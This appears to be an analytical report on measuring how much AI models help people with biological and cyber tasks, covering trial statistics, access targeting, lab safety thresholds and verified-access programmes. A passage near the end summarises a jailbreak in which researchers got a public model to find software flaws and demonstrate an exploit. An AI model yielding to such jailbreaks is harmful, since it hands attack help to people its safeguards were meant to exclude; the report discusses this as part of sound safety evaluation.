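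Other results from the trial support the SecureBio and RAND explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group succeeded, and the models seemed to help most with this task. The models gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, which depended more on computer work. Weak prompts have limited the benefit of AI elsewhere too. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), the journal version of the medical experiment described earlier, models did far better alone than when members of the public used them.

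Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on people's inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The success of internet-only novices at growing cells supports this argument. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, which suggests that inexperience still offers some protection, at least over eight weeks.

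### What a repeat would show

The two explanations predict different results for a repeat of the study with newer models. If practical skill was the main barrier, better advice will give more people a workable plan, but most of those additional people will fail in the laboratory. If bad advice was the main barrier, more people will also complete the laboratory work.

The reanalysis gives a rough upper estimate for the DNA task. If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a correct plan, and 41% of them had finished, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have succeeded, compared with 18% of the internet group. A repeat of the same size would have only about a 56% chance of detecting this difference with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, so another non-significant result wouldn't settle the argument.

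Researchers could test the explanations more directly by adding a third randomised group that receives a correct plan written by an expert. If this group finished much more often than the internet group, bad planning would be a large part of the problem. If it did no better, a lack of practical skill would be the more likely barrier.

The 2025 result may not apply to current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of the effects that disappeared were failures due to limited ability, much like the wrong advice in the DNA task. Queen and Zou could retest each model by rerunning the same prompts, but measuring what novices can do with a new model requires another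 trial.

In a post on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, and four frontier models came out while it was running. Twice-yearly trials would be too slow to inform each release decision, but they could check whether the quicker tests that companies use are accurate. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

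### Novices on computer-based tasks

Models from the same period helped novices much more when the whole task took place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, the longest with a time limit of 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models.

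Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The results for the six sets of written questions came from just ten people without a science background. Each alternated between working with and without models, so the data resemble a set of single-user trials. But the order was fixed instead of random, and ten people are too few to show how much uplift varies between novices. The other 47 participants had some scientific and programming background, and typically did one coding task each, either with or without models.

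Novices with models scored higher than experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert results, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, experts 33% and novices using models 25%. Many novices would have done better by submitting a good model's answer.

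On one problem set, novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because everyone had been given the key research paper, so novices didn't need a model to find it. A study can therefore show no uplift if it gives the comparison group the resource that matters most.

Two explanations fit the contrast with Active Site's trial. Novices may have learned what to do from the models without being able to do it by hand. Or the models may have been good at answering set questions but bad at the planning the DNA task required.

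### Small studies and skilled users

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how little a very small trial can establish. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave five inexperienced employees OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and another five the internet alone. Three of the five with the model completed a standard three-day procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

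Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should describe how people use AI and where they fail, rather than aim for statistical significance. Their observations were useful, for example that an earlier version of the AI with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a government deciding whether a model is safe also needs to know how large an effect the study could have missed, which it can't learn from a description of ten people.

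Many other studies have been small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several with between 8 and 30 participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One study reports that Anthropic's Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70, but the framework classes the analysis as descriptive only. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether the difference between the two models is due to chance.

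Few studies compare users by skill. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students on written planning tasks. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, compared with using the internet alone. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the difference between them could easily be chance. If the difference is real, trials of novices will underestimate the benefit to people who already know some biology.

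### An average that hides a tail

Suppose that everyone has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous project without AI, and that AI raises the chance to 50% for one user in 20 and leaves it unchanged for the rest.

| Users | Success without AI | Success with AI | Successes in 1,000 attempts without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% who gain nothing | 5% | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 5% who gain greatly | 5% | 50% | 2.5 | 25 |
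| Everyone | 5% | 7.25% | 50 | 72.5 |

The average rises by 0.05 × 45, or 2.25 percentage points. In a trial with 75 people per group, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 75) ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 points, so the trial would almost certainly miss the effect. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,800 people per group. Yet successes among 1,000 attempts would rise from 50 to about 72.

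In this example, AI multiplies average success by 1.45, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. Their estimate would be about the same whether every novice gained a little or one in 20 gained tenfold. The trial gives no particular reason to think that a small group gained this much, but it can't rule it out.

Comparing the spread of results, as Munkholm and colleagues did for antidepressants, can't reveal the tail either. If each person succeeds or fails, and p is the share who succeed, the variance is p × (1 − p). The variance depends only on the average, so it adds no information about how much people differ.

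The estimate of 72 successes applies if the people who attempt the project are a random sample of users. The expected number of successes then depends only on the average gain, whether a few people gain a lot or everyone gains a little. The expected number is higher if the people who gain most are also more likely to try. If half of those who try belong to the high-gain group, 1,000 attempts produce 275 successes. Persistence also raises a person's chance of success. Over five independent attempts, someone with a 5% chance each time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone with a 50% chance each time has a 97% chance.

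Researchers could look for a tail of people who benefit much more from AI by giving each person several tasks. Suppose that 75 people with AI each do eight independent tasks, with the same success rates as in the example. If everyone has a 5% chance on each task, researchers would expect fewer than one person on average to succeed at three or more. If one in 20 has a 50% chance, they would expect three or four people to do so. Some people are more able than others, so researchers would have to check that high scorers are rarer in the group without AI.

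### Design lessons from medicine

Medical trials often select patients who are likely to respond to a drug so that a smaller trial can detect its effect. An uplift study could similarly recruit people who have some laboratory experience and have done well on a test of using AI. If half of them belonged to the high-gain group in the example, average success would rise from 5% to 27.5%, and about 40 people per study arm would be enough to detect the increase. The result would apply only to similar people, but these may be the people who matter for a safety decision, since some companies define their safety thresholds by the user's skill. METR expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

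Recording each stage between advice and outcome shows where people fail. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting people who fail one stage start the next with ready-made materials, so that everyone attempts every stage. Otherwise, the later results come only from people who passed the earlier stages, as the 41% in the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis does. Researchers still need to measure the chance of completing the whole sequence without these materials, since success at separate stages may overstate it.

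Researchers should also choose their subgroups before seeing the results, using characteristics measured before random assignment. Hong and colleagues registered most of their subgroup comparisons before they learned who had used AI. They added a comparison by how heavily people used the models, and found that heavier users did no better at growing cells. Using the models more could still make a difference, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

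A trial in which nobody succeeds may not rule out a serious risk. If none of n people succeeds, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ n, so with 75 people the rate could still be as high as 4%. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using about 100 people when studying a highly determined attacker, partly so that the trial can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of users. A trial needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

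When medical researchers want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, they decide in advance how large a difference would matter and test whether they can rule it out. A safety trial could do the same with uplift. If 6% of people succeed without AI and a rise of five percentage points would be unacceptable, researchers would need about 280 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that rise when AI has no effect. They would have to repeat the calculation for any skilled group they were worried about, because a trial can rule out a five-point average rise and still miss a much larger one among a few users.

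## Deciding who gets which model

An employer with a limited number of licences and a company with a dangerous model both have to decide which people get access, using uncertain estimates of uplift. The employer compares each person's gain with the cost of a licence. The company has to weigh the gains of honest users against the harm a few others could do.

### The value of targeting

A treatment rule uses characteristics known in advance to decide who gets access. The simplest one is:

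Give access if the predicted effect for people with characteristics x > the cost of access

The cost and benefit of access need to be in the same unit. If a licence costs as much as an hour of a worker's pay each week, the employer should buy one for any worker predicted to save more than an hour a week. The prediction doesn't have to be statistically significant, because refusing access can also be a mistake.

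The value of a rule is the average net gain per person, counting zero for everyone who doesn't get access. The value of targeting is how much better the rule does than giving access to everyone or to no one, whichever of those is better.

Suppose 60% of a firm's staff would gain four hours a week from an AI system, 40% would lose three, and licences are free.

Access for all = 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 hours per person

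Perfect targeting = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 hours per person

Real predictors make mistakes. If the firm classifies people correctly with probability a, whichever group they belong to, it gives access to a share a of those who would gain and 1 − a of those who would lose:

Targeting = 2.4a − 1.2 × (1 − a) = 3.6a − 1.2

This beats access for all only when a is above two-thirds.

| Chance of classifying a person correctly | Hours gained per person | Compared with access for all |
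|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 60% | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| 67% | 1.20 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.68 | +0.48 |
| 100% | 2.40 | +1.20 |

The firm would be better off ignoring a predictor that is right 60% of the time, even though it does better than a coin toss.

The firm can do better by refusing fewer people. The expected effect is zero for someone with a 3 in 7 (about 43%) chance of gaining, so the firm should refuse only people whose chance is lower. A predictor that correctly identifies 95% of the people who would gain but only 40% of those who would lose yields an average of 1.56 hours per person.

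Licence costs make targeting easier to justify. If each licence costs the equivalent of one hour a week, access for all yields only 0.2 hours, and targeting needs to be right just 53% of the time to beat it. But prediction can take time too. If a four-hour skills test raises accuracy to 80%, the extra 0.48 hours a week takes more than eight weeks to make up for the time spent on the test, and a newer model may have replaced the old one by then.

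An employer can use a randomised trial to check a rule for assigning models. If a fair coin toss decides which of two models each participant gets, about half will get the one the rule would have given them. The average result in that group estimates the average result if the rule were applied to everyone. As with a causal forest, the participants used for the check must be people whose data was not used to choose the rule.

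### How medicine decides when to target

The indication on a drug's label is a treatment rule that states which patients the drug is approved for. Regulators have approved trastuzumab, for example, for breast cancers that make too much of a protein called HER2. The drug attacks that protein and a laboratory test can detect it, so doctors have a reason to expect the drug to help some patients more than others and a good way to predict which ones. In many countries, doctors can still prescribe a drug outside its label if they think a patient will benefit.

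Some drugs are so dangerous to certain people that regulators also restrict distribution. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, but only through registered doctors and pharmacies, with regular pregnancy tests for women who could become pregnant. Such programmes can outlast their usefulness. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that resists other treatments, can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so for years American pharmacists needed a record of recent blood tests before dispensing it. The FDA ended that programme in 2025 because it concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and that ending it would make the drug easier for patients to get.

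Health services also target drugs to save money. NICE, which advises the English health service on what to pay for, can recommend a drug only for patients for whom it is good value. Suppose a drug costs £10,000 per patient and adds one year of healthy life for high-risk patients but 0.2 years for low-risk ones. If the groups are equal in size, the average cost is about £17,000 per healthy year, which looks reasonable, but the cost for low-risk patients alone is £50,000.

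When doctors can't predict well how a patient will respond to a drug, as with the blood-pressure drugs in PHYSIC, they try one and see whether it works. An N-of-1 trial is a careful way of doing this.

### Stages for an employer

An employer can use these methods in order from cheapest to most expensive, and stop once it is clear who should get which model. The cheapest evidence is the average effect in trials of similar work with a similar system. If the average gain is large, losses are rare and licences are cheap, everyone should get a licence.

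If the average effect leaves room for doubt, the employer can look at known effect modifiers. Few characteristics of people have proved reliable, and the kind of task may be a better guide. For example, a consulting firm could allow AI for drafting but require a second opinion on conclusions drawn from mixed evidence, because consultants were wrong more often on that kind of task when they used GPT-4. A rule about tasks also avoids dividing staff into those who get the tool and those who don't.

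A personal trial, using the single-user protocol, suits people for whom the choice of model is still uncertain, but it is worth running only if the result could change that choice. For example, two workers' true time savings could each differ from the prediction, with a standard deviation of three hours a week.

| Predicted saving | Chance that AI slows the worker down | Most that a trial could be worth |
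|---|---|---|
| 1 hour a week | 37% | 46 minutes a week |
| 6 hours a week | 2% | Less than 2 minutes a week |

The last column assumes that effects follow a bell curve and that the trial measures them without error, so a real trial is worth less. Even so, the employer should offer the first worker a trial and give the second a licence without one.

If there are more borderline candidates than licences, the employer can allocate the licences by lottery. This treats the candidates equally, and the employer can then compare winners with losers as a randomised trial.

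### Carrying a result to one's own users

A trial's average applies to the trial's mix of people. Suppose 80% of participants were novices, who saved 25% of their time, and 20% were experts, who saved 5%. The average saving was 21%. A firm where only 30% of the staff are novices should instead expect

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% = 11%

With several modifiers, the analyst gives each participant a weight:

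Weight = share of the firm's staff with these characteristics ÷ share of the trial's participants with them

Here each novice counts as 0.375 of a person and each expert as 3.5. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it then depends mostly on a few people. In a trial of 400, the 80 experts would carry 70% of the weight, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 156 people. Reweighting could not correct for a trial that included no experts.

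The method also assumes that the firm's experts resemble the trial's experts in every other way that affects uplift. In the example, half the trial's experts might use a popular programming language and save 20%, while the other half use an obscure one and lose 10%, giving the average saving of 5%. If all the firm's experts use the obscure language, the firm's true average saving is 0.5%, not 11%. If nobody recorded the language, an analyst can still work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. If licences pay for themselves at a 3% saving, the firm should still buy them unless its experts lose more than about 6%.

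Most studies don't measure how the benefit of AI varies with willingness to take part. Weighting the developers in METR's late-2025 study by experience would not correct for the absence of those who refused to work without AI, because the developers who stayed may differ from them even at the same level of experience.

Reweighting doesn't correct for a change of model, because it adjusts the mix of groups but keeps each group's effect as it was in the trial. A newer model can change those effects or even reverse their order. Giving licences only to experts on the basis of a study of a 2023 model could therefore exclude the people a 2026 model helps most.

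A small local pilot often deserves more weight than a large outside study. Suppose true effects vary between settings by an SD of 0.22 on the log scale, as in medicine, and a firm runs 100 tasks with AI and 100 without. The pilot's standard error is about 0.085, so the shrinkage formula gives it

0.22² ÷ (0.22² + 0.085²) ≈ 0.87

or 87% of the weight, even if the outside estimate is a precise average of many trials. The pilot should include many of the people who will get the licences, because 200 tasks from one person would mostly measure that person.

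### When the harm falls on other people

When AI slows a worker down, much of the loss falls on the worker or the employer. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the help it gives the attacker harms other people. A rule for dangerous capabilities therefore has to consider what users intend as well as how much the model helps them.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people apply for a model that finds flaws in software, and ten of them are criminals. Each honest user produces one unit of benefit. Identity checks let through 95% of honest applicants and 10% of criminals. The table shows the rounded expected net benefit for three levels of harm per criminal who gets access.

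| Policy | Harm of 20 units | Harm of 2,000 units | Harm of 20,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for all | 9,790 | −10,010 | −190,010 |
| Access after checks | 9,470 | 7,490 | −10,510 |
| No access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checks are the best policy over a wide range of harm, but not when the harm is mild or extreme. A company that uses them refuses about 509 people, of whom 500 are honest. When criminals are rare, nearly everyone a company refuses will be honest, even if its checks are good.

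### Safety thresholds based on skill

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines its weapons thresholds by who could use the model. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in November.

| Threshold | Whose uplift counts | What the model would do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
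| New chemical or biological weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit |

The threshold for new weapons explicitly uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. The fixed baseline matters because comparing each new model with last month's could show almost no uplift each time, even if the total uplift since 2023 became very large.

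At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. At the threshold for new weapons, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers would make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

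OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In biology, the High level is partly about help for novices. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT Agent meant that the system might meaningfully help novices create biological agents that cause severe harm. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats help for experts as a separate risk.

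The Critical level for cybersecurity doesn't depend on the user's skill. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. In August OpenAI could not rule out this level for its forthcoming Astra model. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model and limited the released version to defensive work.

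A threshold that ignores user skill makes sense for a model that can work alone. If the model can complete an attack from one sentence of instructions, novices and experts get nearly the same result, and novices gain more because they could do less without it. Screening users by skill then achieves little, so a company has to decide access by who they are and what they intend to do with the model.

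### Verified access in practice

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the project started with about 50 partners and added about 150 organisations in June. Anthropic gave priority for later places to essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

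In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its existing scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access and says that the models on general sale block most cybersecurity work. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, says that higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. According to the summary, individuals can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, but only organisations can apply for the tier that covers red-teaming (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses).

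The newest model in the programme is Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but different safeguards. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic stores users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

OpenAI started with a broader approach. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme uses automated identity checks, and people who prove more about themselves can request more permissive models. OpenAI argued that no central authority should decide who may defend themselves, and that objective criteria should replace case-by-case judgements. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's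 list of about 40 organisations at the time.

The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic now accepts applications from individuals, while OpenAI gave its most capable security model first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Both companies now seem to give wide access to weaker capabilities and narrow access to the strongest ones. This is consistent with the example with 10,000 applicants, where the case for restricting access gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

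### Do the categories work?

The evidence for the skill categories is thin. Neither Active Site's trial nor OpenAI's 2024 test could reliably show how uplift changes with skill, and neither tested anything like a well-funded team with recent PhDs. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The categories are a reasonable way to think about different attackers, but nobody has shown that uplift changes sharply at the level of a science degree.

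Access programmes use different categories. In 2024 Anthropic planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their work was. These criteria concern intentions, which is sensible because an experienced security researcher may be able to do more good with a hacking model than any other user, but also more harm if they are dishonest.

To judge such a programme, outsiders would need to know what share of honest applicants it refuses and what share of malicious ones it accepts. OpenAI's April announcement gives neither figure. Wrongful refusals would be easier to study, because refused applicants can complain or apply again with more evidence. Malicious applicants who get in have good reason to stay quiet, so a company can estimate the share it accepts only by submitting test applications under false identities.

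Restrictions on thalidomide rely on pregnancy tests, but there is no test for whether someone intends to misuse an AI model. Someone can also pass the checks honestly and then misuse the model, or have their password stolen. Anthropic's stricter login rules and stored records should make stolen accounts less useful and easier to detect. However, the stored records are a problem for users such as hospitals, which may not be allowed to let another company keep their data.

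Attackers can also skip verification and try to bypass the public model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The jailbreak therefore gave attackers little or no uplift over tools they already had. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how much uplift they give over existing tools.

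Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Its classifiers already blocked some requests that the company knew were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and it made that margin larger than ever for Fable 5. The average loss to users may be small. On one set of scientific tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a difference it attributes to the safeguards. But the loss falls mainly on people in a few fields, such as security researchers and virologists who haven't been verified.

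A company can avoid some of this sorting by controlling what users receive. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access to the model. The argument is convincing for routine repairs, but this kind of product doesn't help a researcher whose question falls outside what it was built to answer. Companies also have to fix the flaws they find, and in October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

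### Fairness

Selective access can turn a safety decision into a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A bank with a large security team can easily prove who it is and meet strict technical requirements, but a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software may find both difficult. Attackers can reach them just as easily as the bank. Anthropic's free scans for open-source projects, introduced in October, reduce this gap, but the company still chooses the terms.

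Requiring credentials also excludes people. Anthropic has a Claude plan for scientists, but only the lead researcher of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit can register and then add the rest of the group. This rule is quick to check and probably accurate for most applicants, but it leaves out independent scientists, however good their work, and accepts laboratory members on the lead researcher's word. Mistakes do little harm because the plan makes Claude cheaper to use without weakening its safeguards. The same check would be riskier in a programme that removed the blocks on virology.

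An employer that uses group averages to decide who gets AI will deny it to some people who would have benefited, and this may be illegal if the groups are based on age or sex. The average may also be wrong, as it was when doctors withheld aspirin from women. Staff who don't get AI may fall behind in learning to use it, so a rule based on today's uplift can create the difference used to justify it.

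If an employer refuses a worker a model because people in the worker's group benefit little from it on average, the employer should offer a trial to test whether that worker benefits more. A trial can't prove good intentions, so when someone is refused access to dangerous capabilities, the best substitute is an appeal to a person who can look at evidence the automatic check ignored.

Giving everyone the same tool can also affect users unequally. In the Kenyan trial, equal access to the AI adviser widened the gap between weaker and stronger businesses.

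### When one policy for all is better

The targeting example has a general form. If access for all does more good than harm and the predictor is equally accurate for both groups, then

Accuracy needed = total gains ÷ (total gains + total losses)

With gains of 2.4 hours per person and losses of 1.2, the firm needs to be right two-thirds of the time. If the losers lost only half an hour each instead of three hours, losses would fall to 0.2 hours per person and the firm would need to be right 92% of the time. Experience and education have predicted uplift poorly so far, so in that case the firm should give everyone access. If nobody loses time and licences are free, even perfect predictions would not improve on giving everyone access.

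Users can also make targeting unnecessary by deciding for themselves whether to use the tool. If half the people who would lose three hours notice and stop using it, total losses fall to 0.6 and the accuracy required of targeting rises to 80%. This depends on people noticing the loss, which the developers in METR's early-2025 study failed to do. It should work better where failure is obvious, such as a program that doesn't run, than where the lost time is spread over many small delays. It fails completely for misuse, because people who intend harm have the most reason to keep using the tool.

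Sometimes a company can't choose which users get a model. Anyone can run a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, so the developer can only release it to everyone or to no one. A company also can't limit a model to certain users if it can't reliably identify them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users for more than two weeks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

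A company may also decide that its safeguards aren't yet good enough for a public release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause doesn't require predictions about individual users, but it withholds the new models from the many people who would have benefited from them without harming anyone.
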